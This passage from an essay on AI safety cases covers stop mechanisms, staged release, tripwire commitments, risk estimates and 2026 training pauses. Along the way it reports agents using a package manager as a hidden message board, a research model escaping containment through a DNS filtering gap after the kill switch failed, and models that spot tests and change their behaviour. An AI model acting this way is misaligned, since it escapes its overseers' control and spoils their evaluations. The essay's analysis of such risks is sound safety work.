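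An inability argument would not have covered the weak login page, because that harm comes from the agent's lack of skill. For harms caused by mistakes, a developer needs evidence that the agent is competent.

### Arguing that the model wouldn't

A developer can instead argue that its model is trustworthy, meaning that it wouldn't try to cause harm even where it could. If true, this rules out every pathway that requires the model to knowingly do something it shouldn't. A model that reliably respected the limits of its task would not have used a package manager as a message board, even if no safety team had thought of that possibility.

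A well-meaning agent can still be misused, because users can lie. A fraudster might ask for a polite payment reminder and, separately, a copy of a supplier's invoice layout, and the agent would have no reason to refuse either request. It can also act on a mistake of fact, as Anthropic's model did when it broke into real systems because it took them for part of an exercise.

The argument also doesn't cover harm from interactions between agents. Suppose two hundred hospitals each have an agent that orders supplies, and a rumour spreads that a common antibiotic is running short. Each agent sensibly orders an extra month's stock. Together, these orders cause the shortage, and patients at the hospitals that ordered last go without. An auditor who examined any one of these agents would find it helpful and honest.

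Evidence of trustworthiness is hard to collect. If a model behaves well in n independent test sessions, a developer can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in ten million would take about 30 million clean sessions, and the result would apply to real use only if the model behaved the same way outside the tests. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, as 卜 describes them, teams should watch for models that recognise a test and adjust their behaviour.

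### Safeguards that don't need a named hazard

Other protections limit what happens when an argument turns out to be wrong. Four of them would help the agent's company against some of the hazards it hasn't listed:

| Safeguard | Can limit | Doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Harm that needs a file, tool or connection the agent doesn't have | Harm through permitted emails, code and words; exits nobody knew about |
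| Staged release | Faults that appear quickly among a few customers | Slow or hidden harm; harm that arises only at scale |
| Ability to stop | Harm that builds up while someone is watching | A single fast action; harm that nobody notices |
| Ability to reverse | Changes to records or software of which someone has a copy | Leaked secrets, published instructions, deaths |

A staged release could limit the initial losses from a weakness in the login page, but it might not reveal the weakness. If the company starts with 100 firms instead of ten thousand, and each firm that is robbed loses $200,000, the worst case is $20 million instead of $2 billion. However, a thief has little reason to look for the weakness while only 100 firms have it. All 100 could run the code for three months without trouble, and the company would then release the agent to everyone. A staged release works best if someone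 examines what the agent has produced during the first stage, rather than just waiting for complaints.

How much a shutdown helps depends on how quickly it happens. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a rule requiring it to halt a process if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek. By November its research systems could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Most of the remaining delay is therefore in deciding whether to stop. An agent that takes ten actions a minute could take 300 while staff investigate the alert and about six more after they give the order.

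A stop mechanism can also fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September, and that the kill switch didn't work. The model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. A developer that includes "we can always switch it off" in a safety case should have to show the results of recent drills.

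Stopping the agent would also leave its past work in place, so ten thousand weak login pages would still be running. To reverse the harm, the company would need to know which customers received which code and have a way to reach them all, as carmakers do when they recall a faulty brake.

These safeguards reduce the input that better searches couldn't reach, the chance of catastrophe if a major pathway is missing. The earlier illustration put this at 10⁻⁵ a year. Suppose the safeguards would stop nine out of ten such catastrophes, which lowers it to 10⁻⁶. With 80% confidence in claim 4, the total risk is

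0.8 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷,

or two and a half times the limit. With the 98% confidence that good critics might justify, it is about 8 × 10⁻⁸, and the agent passes for the first time.

The figure of nine out of ten is invented, and the company would have to justify its own. It could take past incidents that surprised its staff and count how many the safeguards would have contained. That count might overstate how well the safeguards work, because the worst catastrophes may be the kind that a stop button can't prevent, where the agent takes a single permitted action that nobody can undo.

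### Safety cases that change

In most industries, engineers write a safety case before a system goes into service and seldom need to revise it. Carlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, argued that this won't work for AI because models, their surroundings and people's understanding of the risks all keep changing. They proposed a partly automated system, based on work on self-driving cars, for keeping a safety case current. The developer ties claims in the safety case to measurements, called safety performance indicators, and sets a limit for each one. If a measurement crosses its limit, the system flags the claims that depend on it, and someone has to review them.

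For the agent, one claim might be that the approval step catches 99% of emails to the wrong person. Staff check a sample every week. If the catch rate falls to 96%, the system flags claim 3 about unauthorised actions and the conclusion it supports.

This works well for claims that somebody has written down and found a way to measure, but no indicator in the example would react to the login page. The company therefore also needs an indicator for claim 4. Koopman's surprises are the obvious choice because each one is evidence of a gap. Carlan and colleagues stress that getting the original argument right is still most important, particularly for the most severe risks.

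Developers have since adopted some of this. OpenAI publishes model reports under EU rules and has committed to reconsidering them at least every six months for its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It also has to revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or a new integration makes it riskier. These event-based triggers matter more than the scheduled reviews. In 2026, less than two months passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a six-monthly review could easily have missed the whole episode.

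Updating a report isn't the same as reopening the hazard list, since a team can put new test scores under the old headings. The agent's company could commit to a new hazard search whenever:

- an incident or near miss has a cause that isn't on the list
- the agent gets a new tool, or a customer connects it to a new kind of system
- a new version succeeds at something that the safety case assumes it can't do
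- an assumption behind a dismissed hazard turns out to be false
- another developer discloses an incident that the company's own list would not have predicted

The company should also decide in advance whether the agent keeps running during the search. Otherwise, it will decide under the same commercial pressure that kept the agent running in Mylius's leak scenario.

### Tripwires for a few severe threats

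A developer still has to act while the list is incomplete and the models keep improving. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky proposes concentrating on a few threats. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, called the tripwire, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't. Karnofsky's worked example of a tripwire is the ability to stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

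A good tripwire must meet five conditions. It needs a plausible threat model, and the protections it calls for must be difficult enough to require preparation. Without those protections, there should be a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. A team must be able to design a limit eval from the tripwire's description, and the capability must be one that might arrive fairly soon. Karnofsky suggests six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion and one for automated AI research.

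Karnofsky keeps the list short mainly because a full study of every threat could take years, and by then some of the harm might be impossible to prevent. Companies aren't waiting for thorough analysis before they build larger models, so he thinks they shouldn't wait for it before committing to protections either. He presents the six as educated guesses and expects further work to remove some and add others.

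This is a sensible way to decide what to prepare for, but it would be misleading as a hazard list because the conditions exclude dangers for reasons other than being unlikely. The login page fails at least two of them, because $2 billion is too little damage and automatic code scanning is too easy a remedy. Karnofsky also gives fraud as a case where the damage might stay limited, because early losses would prompt banks to improve their defences. That is reasonable for harms that start small, but an unlisted catastrophe may come without warning.

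### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks, the newest from March 2025, and compared the developers' position to walking into a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid stepping on the ones it still can't detect. They found that most frameworks attempted the first, some had started on the second, and the third was largely absent.

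Collman and colleagues give persuasion as one obvious counterexample. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the capability well enough, but it also promised a compelling case that no threat model it wasn't evaluating carried substantial risk. Anthropic made that promise separately for each capability threshold, so it may have meant only threats of the same kind. But Collman and colleagues are right that a poor understanding of a risk is no reason to think it is small.

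One proposal is that each developer should publish an estimate of the total risk, including the risk from unknown pathways, along with the residual risk it will accept and an explanation of both numbers. If the estimate is too high, the developer should stop or say openly why it is going ahead.

Nobody has a good method for estimating the remainder, so a company under pressure could pick whatever figure allowed it to continue. Collman and colleagues accept that the figure may be a guess, but want it published so that others can challenge it. This seems right, since leaving the remainder out amounts to setting it to zero.

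Their standard is a harder problem. For superintelligent AI, they consider addressing "almost all" catastrophic threats a failure, and no search for hazards could meet that standard. Their argument therefore supports not building such systems at all, and they believe that building them would most likely lead to disaster. Someone who doubts this can still accept their narrower criticism, which applies equally to an event with 1,000 deaths.

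In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a halt is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and AI can be built safely. Amodei writes that with the right choices, developers can make the risks "very small". Collman and colleagues want developers to state how small the risks would be and what evidence supports that estimate.

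The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. A developer could use tripwires to decide which protections to build first and still publish its best estimate of the risk from everything else. The disagreement is over what should happen when the estimated risk is too high, and whether the developer may carry on while it learns more.

### Buying time

Two developers chose to slow down during 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold.

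Each side of the argument can cite one of these reasons. The tripwire worked as intended for Astra's hacking ability, because OpenAI had committed in 2025 to require safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reached a Critical threshold. But the Hugging Face incident involved cooperation between agents, which was not on the published list, and OpenAI had to improvise its response.

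刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI used smaller training runs during the slowdown to observe its models, check its safeguards and gather evidence about alignment. Its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A month later, the September escape led to another pause. OpenAI had not found the gap in DNS filtering during the extra time, though it may have found other gaps that it hasn't described.

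No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated aims were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

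Better security and better alignment both suit a developer that doesn't trust its own list. Better security blocks every pathway that starts with someone stealing the model, and better alignment blocks many that start with the model itself, but neither does much about honest mistakes or misuse. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to projects that include alignment. Even six weeks of 100 people's time comes to more than 11 person-years, and Google's pilot of STPA took less than one. Anthropic could use a small part of that time for a systematic hazard search and keep the rest for security and alignment.

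Outsiders have trouble judging what a pause achieves. 刘 quotes online commenters who asked what evidence would let users verify that OpenAI had met its own requirements, and others who suspected that "safety" could become an excuse for a training run that was going badly. A developer could address both concerns by publishing, at the start of a pause, the conditions for ending it. For the agent's company, these might be that the stop mechanism has worked in ten unannounced drills, that a new outside team has searched for hazards, and that the company has dealt with every major hazard the team found. If the team is still finding major hazards in January, the pause should continue.
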